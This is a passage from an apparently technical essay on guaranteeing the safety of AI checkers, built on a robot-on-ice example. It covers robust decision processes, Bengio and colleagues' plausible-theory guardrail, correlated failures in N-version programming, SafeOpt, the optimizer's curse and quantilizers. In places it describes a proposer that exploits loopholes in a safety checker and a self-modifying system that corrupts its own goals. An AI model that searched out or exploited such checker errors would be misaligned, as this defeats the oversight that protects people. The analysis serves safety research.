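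Bengio and colleagues, whose Bayesian oracle is one attempt at such a design, call it an open question whether and how the programme can be realised. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of research on the safety of learned world models, Yu (2026) argues that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. Yu is writing about world models in general, but the point also applies to checking each step against many models. Having ten formulas for ice strength protects the robot if one formula is wrong, but not if all ten take their input from the same faulty thermometer.

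### Errors that stay the same and errors that change

Designers who use a set of models also have to decide whether which model in the set is correct can change during a run. Suppose the robot takes 100 steps and its steering is off by 1 centimetre to the left or right at each one. If the error always points the same way, the robot finishes 1 metre off course. If the direction is random at each step, the errors mostly cancel. Their variances add up to $100 \times 1 = 100$ square centimetres, so the typical drift is the square root of that, 10 centimetres. The drift exceeds 30 centimetres in only about two runs in 1,000.

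In the third case, an imagined opponent chooses a new error at each step to do the most harm. The opponent can also push the robot 1 metre off course but, unlike a constant error, can first let the errors cancel for 50 steps so that the robot learns to rely on its steering before the push.

Researchers have studied this choice in robust Markov decision processes. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$, moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ and receives a reward $r$. A reward that comes $t$ steps later is discounted by a factor of $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is below 1. In the robust version, the agent knows only that $P$ lies in some set, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest worst-case total of discounted rewards.

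The worst case is easiest to compute if the set is "rectangular", a term that Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, used for sets with the structure this requires. In the simplest form, the opponent can choose the probabilities for each pair of state and action separately, whatever it chose for the others. The best worst-case value $v(s)$ of being in state $s$ then satisfies

$$v(s) = \max_a \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big),$$

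where $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is the set of probabilities allowed for that pair. Without the minimum, this is the standard equation for an ordinary decision process, which a computer solves by going through the states again and again. The minimum adds one small, separate problem for each pair. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, found a way to describe the uncertainty so that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost".

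Salt does not fit this description, because it links the patches. If one patch is salt ice, they probably all are. Grand-Clément (2026), in lecture notes also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows why such links make the computation hard. Suppose an agent travels between towns joined by one-way roads. It makes no decisions and earns 1 whenever it is in its home town. The opponent sets the chance of taking each road and wants to keep the agent away from home. The chances on the roads out of each town must add up to 1, and a further rule links the towns by requiring the same of the roads into each town. The opponent's best possible result is then a tour that passes through every town once before returning home. Computing the worst case would therefore show whether such a tour exists, and nobody has a fast method for that problem. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs (2026)*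 notes that without any restriction on the set, even an approximate answer is hard to compute.

A checker's task is easier if its set is a short list of complete models. It can calculate the risk of a proposed plan under each model and take the highest figure, so doubling the number of models about doubles the work. But Grand-Clément reports that finding the best plan is hard in general even with just two models, so the difficulty falls mainly on the proposer.

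Rectangular sets are easy to compute with, but they can lead to very cautious choices. One of Grand-Clément's examples works like a game with two doors. One door leads to a room with a prize worth 1 and the other to an empty room, and after each visit the agent returns to choose again. The table gives the best total the agent can guarantee on average with $\gamma = 0.9$. For comparison, always choosing the door to the prize would be worth 4.74.

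| What the opponent may do | Best guaranteed total |
|---|---|
| Place the prize once, before the game starts | 4.29 |
| Move the prize before each choice | 2.37 |
| Move the prize after seeing each choice | 0 |

If the prize stays put, the agent guesses once at random, sees where it ends up, and chooses correctly from then on. If the prize can move before each choice, past visits are no help, and the agent can do no better than guess at random every time. If it can move after each choice, the agent always finds an empty room. The last row corresponds to the simplest kind of rectangular set, because that set allows both doors to lead to the empty room, which never happens in the actual game. Grand-Clément proves that, in general, the worst case over an error that changes after each choice is the same as the worst case over a fixed error in the smallest rectangular set that contains the original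 set.

A rectangular set can therefore be a safe choice even for an error that never changes, since it includes every fixed error along with many impossible combinations. However, the agent gives up the benefit of learning. If the lake is either all salt or all fresh, the robot can learn about all 1,000 patches by drilling a single hole near the shore, but a checker that treats each patch separately would learn only about the drilled patch.

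Assuming that errors change at random is far more dangerous. If the error were in fact constant, engineers who planned for a typical drift of 10 centimetres after 100 steps would underestimate it by a factor of ten. After 10,000 steps, they would underestimate it by a factor of 100.

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* describes two compromises between the extremes. In one, the opponent chooses separately for each state but not for each action. The other resembles models in which a few shared features, which could include salt level, determine all the probabilities. Both still allow efficient computation.

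### Keeping the true theory in the set as evidence arrives

For errors that stay fixed, the checker should drop models that the evidence has ruled out without dropping the true one by bad luck. Bengio and colleagues address this problem by imagining a committee whose members each have a theory of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the others could outvote the one who is right. Acting on the most pessimistic estimate is safe, but it lets the least sensible member decide. The researchers propose using the most pessimistic estimate from the members whose theories are still plausible.

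Averaging can miss a risk. In the lake example, the risk of a step averaged over fresh and salt lakes is about one in 10,000. A checker with a limit of one in 1,000 would approve every step, even on a salt lake, where the true risk is one in 100.

Bengio and colleagues give each theory $\tau$ a prior weight and update it by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. A theory counts as plausible if its current weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of all theories that are at least as likely, itself included. Write $\tau^*$ for the true theory and $w_0$ for its prior weight. If $\alpha < \delta w_0$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

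$$P(\text{harm at } t \mid \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau\ \text{plausible at } t} P(\text{harm at } t \mid \tau) \quad \text{for every step } t.$$

With probability $1-\delta$, all the bounds hold for the whole run, however long it is. They hold together because they depend on the same event, that the weight of the true theory never falls below $\delta w_0$.

1. Compare the true theory with a rival $\tau$. After an observation $z$, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the rival against the truth by $P_\tau(z)/P_{\tau^*}(z)$. Since the true theory generates $z$, the average of this factor is
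$$\sum_z P_{\tau^*}(z)\,\frac{P_\tau(z)}{P_{\tau^*}(z)} \le \sum_z P_\tau(z) = 1,$$
so no rival gains on the truth on average.
2. If $w_t$ is the weight of the true theory at time $t$, then $1/w_t$ is the sum of these odds over all theories. It therefore doesn't rise on average either, which makes it a supermartingale like the ones Steinhardt proposed. The chance that such a quantity ever grows to $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$.
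3. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, $w_t$ always stays above $\delta w_0$, which is more than $\alpha$. The combined weight of any group of theories is at most 1, so the true theory always counts as plausible, and the highest plausible estimate of harm is at least as high as the true one.

Suppose the robot can test the water through a drilled hole. Fresh water always reads as fresh, but salt water also reads as fresh one time in 20. Salt has a prior weight of 1 per cent, and the engineers set $\delta$ to 1 per cent. This means $\alpha$ has to be below 0.0001, and they choose 0.00005. At first salt is plausible, so the checker allows only steps that would be safe on salt ice. One fresh reading reduces the weight of salt to about 0.0005, which is still above $\alpha$. A second reduces it to about 0.000025, which is below $\alpha$, so the checker drops the salt theory. On a salt lake,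 both readings would be wrong one time in 400, well within the 1 per cent that the theorem allows. Over all lakes, the chance that the robot is on salt ice and treats it as fresh falls from 1 per cent to 0.0025 per cent.

If the checker blocks every action whose highest plausible risk is above a limit $C$, the union bound gives a total for the run:

$$P(\text{harm within } T \text{ steps}) \le P(\tau^* \text{ not among the theories}) + \delta + TC.$$

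The first two terms don't grow with $T$. The designers can make $\delta$ smaller by lowering $\alpha$, but then more theories stay plausible for longer, and the checker blocks more. They also have to guess how small $w_0$ might be, because they don't know which theory is true. If the true theory has a prior weight of one in a million, $\alpha$ must be below one in 100 million to give the same 1 per cent.

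Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for observations that are independent and all come from the same distribution. In this case, the true theory eventually becomes the most likely, and a simpler bound holds from then on. But the theorem does not establish when this happens, so the bound is of little use for a robot whose first step could be fatal.

### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten known yes-or-no features. A lever's average reward is the number of features it has that appear on a hidden list, with random noise added to each pull. The machine explodes if a reward is above a threshold, so the levers with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, and the agent starts by giving them all equal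 weight.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The results from this game therefore don't show that the more complicated rule beats averaging.

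For comparison, one guardrail was given the true hidden list. With a limit of 10 per cent risk per pull, it still let many episodes end in an explosion, because that limit was too loose for the number of pulls. If every pull had exactly a 10 per cent risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls would be $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or about 93 per cent.

The true list was always one of the 1,024 candidates and had the same weight as the rest. The experiment therefore tested how cautious the guardrails were, but not what happens when the true list is missing.

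### When the truth is not in the set

Bengio and colleagues point out that if the observations are independent and the true theory is not among those considered, belief settles on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, which roughly measures how well a theory predicts the data overall. The closest theory can still be badly wrong about danger. Suppose the lake is slightly salt, and one patch in 1,000 breaks under a test load. The checker has only two theories: fresh ice, which breaks one time in a million, and salt ice, which breaks one time in 100.

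In 1,000 tests, about one patch breaks, which multiplies the odds of salt ice against fresh ice by 10,000. Each patch that holds reduces those odds by about 1 per cent, so the other 999 together divide them by about 23,000. The fresh-ice theory therefore gains overall, and with enough tests the checker permanently drops the salt-ice theory. It then reports one in a million as the highest plausible risk, although the true risk is 1,000 times as high. A third theory, for slightly salty ice, would solve the problem, but someone would have to think of it first.

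The theories may also be less independent than the designers intend. A trained neural network would probably have to estimate the weights and risks, because exact calculation is too slow. An error in that network could affect the figures for every theory at once, and Bengio and colleagues worry that the component that proposes actions might learn to exploit loopholes in the network. The drill has the same weakness, because if its probe ices over and reads "fresh" whatever the water, the second reading adds no information.

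### Whether different models fail separately

Models built by separate teams may still share such errors. N-version programming was meant to avoid shared errors in software by having several teams write a program to the same specification and using the majority output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that the programs tend to fail together even when the teams never meet.

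Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all possible teams whose program would fail on input $x$. Pick two teams at random, without letting the choice of one affect the other. On a given input, both programs fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Now pick the input at random too. If $\mu$ is the average of $\theta$ over inputs and $\sigma^2$ is its variance, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = \mu^2 + \sigma^2.$$

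If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be $\mu^2$. The extra term is zero only if every input that comes up is equally hard, which is very unlikely. If one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

The extra term can be much larger than $\mu^2$. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, 98.98 per cent of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes between 1 and 10 per cent of programs to fail. A single program fails on about two in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about one input in 24 million. Under the formula, they fail together on about six in a million, roughly 145 times as often. To get the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, designers would need 17 programs, compared with five if failures were independent.

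A majority vote can also get worse as more programs join. If 60 per cent of teams make the same mistake about some input, a large enough vote will almost always get that input wrong. Requiring every model to approve a step is safer in this respect, because a dangerous step gets through only if all $N$ checks fail. The probability of that is $E[\theta^N]$, which can't rise as $N$ grows. Suppose 1 per cent of lakes are salt and half of all teams forget about salt. With ten randomly chosen teams, the chance that a lake is salt and every team has forgotten about salt is $0.01 \times 0.5^{10}$, or about one in 100,000. If all teams forget about salt, the chance is 1 per cent, however many take part.

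Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over randomly chosen teams. A particular pair of programs may fail on entirely different inputs, so designers who deliberately choose different methods could do better than the formula suggests. For example, one team might calculate ice strength from physics while another relies on records of vehicles that fell through.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran a million random tests and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of tests. But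 two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. Some of the mistakes were ones many people might make. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding.

Supporters of N-version programming objected that the students had worked too casually. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. They added that a NASA study of 20 programs had also found that failures were not independent. They had concluded only that independence did not hold for their programs, not that using several versions is useless. They also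 found that quite different faults could make programs fail together, so comparing the code for identical mistakes would not reveal this risk.

Language models have made it much cheaper to produce many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with this. These versions may still fail together, as different language models did in Li's tests. Designers also cannot easily establish by testing that versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

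Knight and Leveson's students all worked from one specification, which the researchers had carefully corrected beforehand, and the reference program solved the same problem. If the specification had described the radar wrongly, all 28 programs could have given the same wrong answer, and the researchers would have recorded no failure.

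## How many steps can one modelling error defeat?

All the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment would have shared an error in the specification, but that error might have affected every launch decision or only those about missiles flying very low. The number of checks that share an error therefore doesn't determine how many steps it affects. In the formula for the risk floor, $q(1-(1-r)^T)$, the share of steps affected helps determine $r$, the chance that a step fails if the model is wrong.

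### Salt under the whole lake, or thin ice beside a bridge

Let $u$ be the share of steps at which the error makes a difference, and $d$ the chance that such a step fails. If the other steps are safe, then

$$r = u\,d.$$

Salt weakens the ice everywhere, so $u$ is 1, and $r$ is the 1 per cent that the engineers feared. Suppose instead that the lake is certainly fresh, but the model may have a wrong rule for ice around bridge piers, where moving water thins the ice from below. If one step in 10,000 lands beside a pier and half of those steps break the ice, $r$ is 0.005 per cent. The table gives the risk floor for each error, assuming a 1 per cent chance that the model contains it.

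| Number of steps | Salt | Wrong rule about piers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.39% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 0.99% |

For the usual crossing of 1,000 steps, salt is about 20 times as dangerous. On a very long run the difference almost disappears, because the robot eventually comes to a bad pier. A robot that walks alongside the bridge has a much larger $u$ than one that keeps to open ice, even though both use the same faulty model, so a failure rate measured on one route may be a poor estimate for another.

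A false limit doesn't always lead to a failed step. On a salt lake, all 1,000 of the checker's limits are false, but only about ten of the patches would break. Some experiments count false limits and others count failed steps, and the two counts can differ greatly.

### Classifiers that missed every label

Li tested an error that affects every limit. He took the first-stage classifiers from his network-traffic experiment, whose label sets should miss the true label at most 5 per cent of the time, and ran each one on the dataset it had not learned from, with the same cut-off. He tested six models in both directions between the two datasets, which gave 12 settings with 2,000 samples in each. In all 12, every label set left out the true label.

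The classifiers' top guess was still right for 78 per cent of samples in one setting, but for as few as 0.6 per cent in another. The sets failed because a label enters the set only if the model gives it a high enough probability, and Li had chosen the cut-off to suit familiar traffic. One model's cut-off was 98.8 per cent, but on the new traffic it never gave the true label more than 86.6 per cent.

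The guarantee limited the miss rate to 5 per cent, but the actual rate was 100 per cent. The failure was easy to see, because between 95.7 and 100 per cent of the sets were empty, compared with at most about 5 per cent expected on familiar traffic. A system that passed every empty set to a human analyst would have created a lot of work but done little damage. The exception is the setting where 95.7 per cent of sets were empty. There, about 86 of the 2,000 sets contained only wrong answers, and an analyst relying on empty sets as a warning would have received none for those samples.

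Li's paper is a single-author preprint, so these results are provisional until someone repeats them. He could test only the first stage this way because the two datasets use different labels for the second, so the experiment doesn't show how one shift affects several steps of the same run. Moving a classifier to a different dataset is also a drastic change. A milder one might leave more of the sets filled with wrong labels, which would do less damage to the guarantee but also give less warning.

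### One constant behind every trial

In some methods, the guarantee for a whole run depends on a single assumption. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which searches for a machine's best setting while trying only settings it predicts are safe. SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimisation, in which a program builds a statistical model of an unknown function from noisy trials and uses the model to choose the next trial.

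The robot could use the same method to explore the lake. Let $f(x)$ be the strength of the ice at spot $x$, and $h$ the lowest strength that will hold the robot. The robot starts from a few spots that are known to be safe. After each measurement, it updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate $\mu_t(x)$ for every spot and a measure of uncertainty $\sigma_t(x)$. If the assumptions hold, then

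$$P\big(|f(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)\ \text{for every spot } x \text{ and every time } t\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

If the true strength stays within the margins everywhere and at all times, the robot never steps on ice weaker than $h$. This single event covers every step, so the chance of any unsafe step is at most $\delta$ however long the run is, with no need to add up the risks of separate steps.

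The width of the margins depends on

$$\beta_t = B + N_t,$$

where $N_t$ comes from the measurement noise and the data so far. $B$ is an upper limit on the norm of $f$, a single number that is larger for functions with bigger and sharper variations. The engineers have to supply $B$ before the first step. If it is too small, the margins are too narrow at every spot and every time, and the theorem no longer guarantees the safety of any step.

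In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each, with fresh noise every time and $\delta$ set to 1 per cent. They also tested a fixed $\beta$ of 2, because earlier programs had used constants such as 2, 3 or 4 instead of calculating the value the theory requires.

| What the researchers assumed | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started |
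|---|---|---|---|
| $B = 2.5$, too low | 0.86% | 13.4% | 3.2% |
| $B = 10$, correct | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| $B = 20$, too high | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| Fixed $\beta$ of 2 | 3.95% | 28.6% | 1.9% |

With $B$ at a quarter of its correct value, the average rate of unsafe runs was still below the guaranteed limit of 1 per cent. But SafeOpt's guarantee applies to each function separately, and the rate for the worst function was 13 times that limit. The wrong constant removed the guarantee for all 100 functions but caused frequent failures on only some of them, and an engineer with one machine to tune can't tell in advance whether it is one of the bad cases. Choosing a very large $B$ to be safe doesn't work well either, because at twice the correct value about two-thirds of the runs never got started.

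Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm and found none that would let an engineer calculate a limit from ordinary knowledge about a machine. They proposed using two other assumptions for safety: a limit $E$ on the measurement error, and a limit $L$ on how fast $f$ can change with distance. After measuring $y$ at spot $x$, the robot may go to any spot $x'$ where

$$y - E - L\,|x-x'| \ge h.$$

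The true strength at $x$ is at least $y-E$, and it can fall by at most $L$ per metre, so this rule never permits an unsafe step if both limits are right. In the tests, the rule produced no unsafe runs, and only about one run in 5,000 failed to start. It also found better settings, averaging 91 on a scale where 0 is the safety threshold and 100 is the best possible result, compared with 82 for SafeOpt with the correct $B$.

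The new rule still depends on constants that every step uses. Suppose the robot needs a strength of 0.6 megapascals, measures 1.0 with an error of at most 0.1, and assumes that the strength changes by at most 0.1 per metre. It may then walk up to 3 metres. If the strength really drops by 0.3 per metre near an underwater spring, the ice could be too weak beyond 1 metre and have no strength left at 3. Steps away from the spring would be as safe as before. If an assumption that supports every check is false in only one part of the lake, the guarantee for the whole run is lost, but $r$ may stay small.

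The tests can't show how often such an error would cause harm, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated $L$ from the true functions and added 10 per cent. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that $L$ and the noise limit are also unknown in practice, and that $L$ is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Like *PACSBO* (2024), it proposes estimating the norm from data collected during the run, but every trial that supplies the data already has to be safe. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest getting $L$ from physics or detailed simulations instead. This seems better where the physics is well understood, because an engineer can at least say what a limit on slope means and argue about whether it is right.

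### Does search seek out the error?

An error that affects few situations may still affect many steps if the proposer keeps choosing those situations. Suppose that one in 10,000 possible actions is dangerous, and that the model wrongly approves these actions and rates them above all the safe ones. A proposer that picks an approved action at random will rarely pick a dangerous one, but one that takes the highest-rated of many candidates will do so whenever the candidates include one. If $n$ candidates are drawn at random, the chance that at least one is dangerous is $1-(1-0.0001)^n$.

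| Candidates considered at each step | Chance that the chosen action is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

With 100,000 candidate actions, a fault in one small part of the model causes nearly as much harm as a model that is wrong about everything. This happens even if the proposer isn't hostile, as long as it is good at finding actions that the model rates highly.

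A milder form of the problem affects anyone who compares estimates and picks the best. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if no single estimate is biased. Let $\theta_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ its estimate, and suppose each estimate is right on average. If $i^*$ is the option with the highest estimate, then

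$$E[V_{i^*}] = E[\max_i V_i] \ge \max_i E[V_i] = \max_i \theta_i \ge E[\theta_{i^*}].$$

The winning option's estimate is therefore at least as high, on average, as its true value. For example, if three options are all worth exactly 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 100,000 such options, it averages about 4.4. The overestimate is smaller when the options differ in value. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some figures affected by a simulation error, but this finding remained true.

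With normally distributed errors, increasing the number of candidates from three to 100,000 makes the disappointment only about five times as large. Search is far more dangerous if a few errors are enormous, as in the table above, because it finds them. To judge how much search matters, a designer therefore has to know about the model's worst errors, and its typical error is a poor guide to those.

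Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates by Bayesian methods. In the simplest case, the true values have an average of $m$ and a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The corrected estimate is then

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V_i - m).$$

If the true values vary as much as the errors do, the correction moves each estimate halfway back to the average. This removes the disappointment if the designers have described the values and the errors correctly. But their description is another model, and it can be wrong too. If they don't know that one action in 10,000 is wildly overrated, they will correct for ordinary errors and the dangerous action will still rank first.

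This assumes that the dangerous actions get high ratings. If the model's mistakes about safety were unrelated to its ratings, the highest-rated approved action would be dangerous only one time in 10,000, however many candidates the proposer considered. In practice they probably are related. A shortcut over thin ice gets a high rating because it is short, so if the checker wrongly approves it, it is likely to outrank the safe routes. The connection is stronger if one network both predicts the outcomes and scores the plans. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, that such designs can suffer common-mode failures, in which one fault affects several parts at once.

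Studies of agents that plan with learned world models give this worry some support. Wang and colleagues cite MOPO and MOReL, two methods for learning to act from a fixed set of recorded data. Research on both found that planners tend to choose actions that the data hardly cover, where the model's predictions are least reliable. Planners can be made to avoid actions with uncertain predicted outcomes, but work on a third method, COMBO, found cases in which the model's uncertainty estimates were unreliable.

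A model can be accurate on average and still mislead the agent. In the example with 100,000 candidates, it is right about 99.99 per cent of actions but wrong about almost every action the agent takes. Wang and colleagues point out that a model's stated confidence can likewise be right on average but wrong for the plans the planner selects. However, the experiments the survey covers mostly measured performance on simulated tasks, and don't establish that model errors caused every later failure. They show that search can select for model errors, but not how often the resulting plans would pass a separate safety check.

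### Quantilizers

One reply is to search less hard, as Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximization for Limited Optimization* (2016). The designers start with a base distribution, a random way of choosing actions that they consider reasonably safe, such as imitating the steps of experienced ice guides. A quantilizer ranks these actions by estimated value and picks one at random from the top share $s$, for example the top 1 per cent.

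Restricting the choice to the top 1 per cent can make an action at most 100 times as likely as it was before. If the base distribution picks a dangerous action with probability $c$, then

$$P(\text{the quantilizer picks a dangerous action}) \le \frac{c}{s}.$$

The same argument limits the expected harm of any kind to $1/s$ times its value under the base distribution. The limit holds even if the designers don't know which actions are dangerous or what the model has got wrong about them. Unlike the danger from taking the single best action, this limit doesn't grow as the proposer considers more candidates.

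The protection weakens as the number of steps grows. The next table again assumes that one action in 10,000 is dangerous and that the model rates the dangerous ones highest, with independent choices at each step.

| How the agent chooses | Danger per step | Danger over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the base distribution | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| From the top 10% | 0.1% | 63% |
| From the top 1% | 1% | 99.996% |

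If a quantilizer samples from the top fraction $s$ of actions, and its base distribution picks a dangerous action with probability $c$, then by the union bound the total risk over $T$ steps is at most $Tc/s$. To keep it below 1 per cent over 1,000 steps while choosing from the top 1 per cent, the designers would need a base distribution that picks a dangerous action at most once in 10 million choices. The quantilizer works well if they have such a distribution, and otherwise only delays the failure.

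The limit is much weaker when harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose ten steps are each harmless alone but break off a slab of ice when taken in a certain order. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately can make each one up to $1/s$ times as likely, and so the whole sequence up to $(1/s)^{10}$ times as likely. Even if it chooses from the top 10 per cent of actions ($s = 0.1$), the sequence can become 10 billion times as likely.

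The agent could instead choose a complete plan from the top share of plans, which keeps the factor at $1/s$ for the whole run. It would perform worse, because picking one plan from the best tenth is much weaker selection than picking from the best tenth at every step. And if 9.5 per cent of the guides' 1,000-step routes contain a dangerous action, as in the first row of the table, up to 95 per cent of the plans in the top tenth could contain one.

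Quantilizers also do not protect against errors that the base distribution shares. If the guides trained on fresh-water lakes, one in 100 of their steps might break the ice on a salt lake. The limit for a quantilizer choosing from the top 1 per cent is then 100 per cent, so it could break the ice every time. Taylor's proposal is useful mainly against errors that are rare under the base distribution but that search would make common.

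### One cause with many effects

To count a system's modelling errors, we have to decide what counts as one error. Wang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest point at which something relevant to safety went wrong, and treat later effects as the spread of that error rather than as separate causes. Suppose the engineers collected no data on salt ice, so the strength formula was wrong, so the planner ranked a dangerous route first, and the robot fell in. By this rule, the only cause is the missing data.

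The rule affects the repaired sum, in which the engineers add the chance that each assumption is false. If they listed the missing data, the wrong formula, the wrong ranking and the bad route separately, at 1 per cent each, they would get 4 per cent when the real figure is 1 per cent. But some later faults have their own causes. If the model had flagged the ice as unfamiliar and the planner had ignored the warning, the engineers would have to add the probability of the planner's fault too.

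Engineers usually can't apply the rule by looking at the accident alone. A robot might have ended up in the water because of a bad formula, a faulty thermometer or a motor that responded too late. Wang and colleagues argue that finding the earliest fault requires records of what the system observed, what it predicted for each alternative, which action it chose and which action it carried out.

Such records can extend an error to more steps. Suppose the robot decides to step onto a weak patch and an emergency stop holds it back. If the log wrongly records that the robot took the step and the ice held, a model trained on the log will learn that similar patches on every lake are strong, and $u$ will grow with each update. Wang and colleagues report that how researchers recorded such interventions mattered in simulated experiments on training a policy, but that those experiments didn't test whether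 bad records make a world model less safe.

### What engineers would have to measure

To find out how many steps an error can defeat, engineers could compare the failure rate among approved actions drawn at random with the rate among actions the agent selects. If the two are equal, the search isn't favouring actions that the model gets wrong, and $r$ is roughly the value estimated from ordinary testing. In the example with 100,000 candidates, the rate among selected actions would be about 10,000 times the rate among random ones. Repeating the comparison with 10, 1,000 and 100,000 candidates would show whether the gap grows as the proposer gets better at searching. Wang and colleagues found few studies that measure both a model's confidence about dangerous actions and the risk of the plans chosen from its predictions.

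The engineers would also need to record which lake each failure came from. Failures concentrated on a few lakes, but across all kinds of ice, suggest an error like the one about salt, while failures on many lakes but always beside a pier suggest one bad rule.

If one approved action in 10,000 is dangerous, the random part of the comparison needs about 30,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one failure. The selected actions can need far fewer, because if search does find the error nearly every time, the first few tests will probably reveal it. The tests have to use real ice, or a simulator that doesn't share the checker's model, because in a simulator built on the fresh-water formula the robot would cross every salt lake without falling in.

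## Can the error be measured, or found before it does harm?

An error that testing misses may still be found once the system is running. In an early online discussion of self-modifying AI, one commenter expressed this hope in reply to Yudkowsky's argument that separate risks make failure almost certain over a billion rewrites. The commenter wrote that nobody can assume a bug will last that long, because the fourth or tenth version might fix what the designers missed, perhaps with people and machines working together.

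The reply was that the system makes these rewrites itself. If the bug is in the code that judges rewrites, the system may label faulty code as sound, so there is no reason to expect later versions to fix the bug, and they may add more. Someone else pointed out that the kind of error matters, because trial and error might push a system towards competence, but nothing similar pushes it towards one particular goal. The first commenter then conceded that success wasn't inevitable, but maintained that the argument for near-certain failure was wrong.

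The first commenter seems right about that narrower claim, provided that something outside the faulty part can notice the fault. A robot that judges ice only by its fresh-water formula will never discover that the formula is wrong. But the robot also stands on the ice, and each step tests the formula a little.

### What safe steps teach

Take the lake's usual figures: a chance $q$ of 1 per cent that it is salt, and a chance of breaking at each step of $r = 1$ per cent on salt ice and $\varepsilon =$ one in a million on fresh ice. After $n$ safe steps, Bayes' rule gives

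$$P(\text{salt} \mid n \text{ safe steps}) = \frac{q(1-r)^n}{q(1-r)^n + (1-q)(1-\varepsilon)^n}.$$

The next table gives the results.

| Safe steps so far | Chance that the lake is salt | Chance that salt ice would have broken by now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.91% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 0.37% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.007% | 99.3% |

After 500 safe steps the engineers can almost rule out salt. But the middle column falls only because the right-hand column rises. If 100 robots set out on salt lakes, about 63 fall through in the first 100 steps, and the remaining robots have better prospects because those 63 are gone. The risk floor of 1 per cent already includes these losses. When the only sign of an error is the accident itself, learning from safe steps doesn't lower the total risk.

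Investigating an accident can still protect later robots. Suppose the engineers send robots out one at a time, each to a new lake. At a risk of 1.1 per cent per crossing, they lose the first one after about 90 crossings on average, and the odds are about ten to one that it was on a salt lake. If they examine the wreck and find brine, they can add a salt test, which cuts the risk for later robots to about 0.1 per cent. This is how a bug gets fixed by the tenth generation. It works for robots because the engineers survive the accident and can investigate it without relying on the faulty checker. If a self-modifying system corrupts its own goals, there may be nobody left who can do the same.

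Safe operation provides no evidence about an error that matters only in conditions the system has not yet met. Suppose the model is right about cold ice but may be wrong about ice in a thaw. A step in the cold is equally likely to be safe whether or not the model contains the error, so the two likelihoods in Bayes' rule cancel. If the engineers began with a 1 per cent chance of such an error, their estimate should still be 1 per cent after 50,000 safe steps in the cold.

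### How far testing can go

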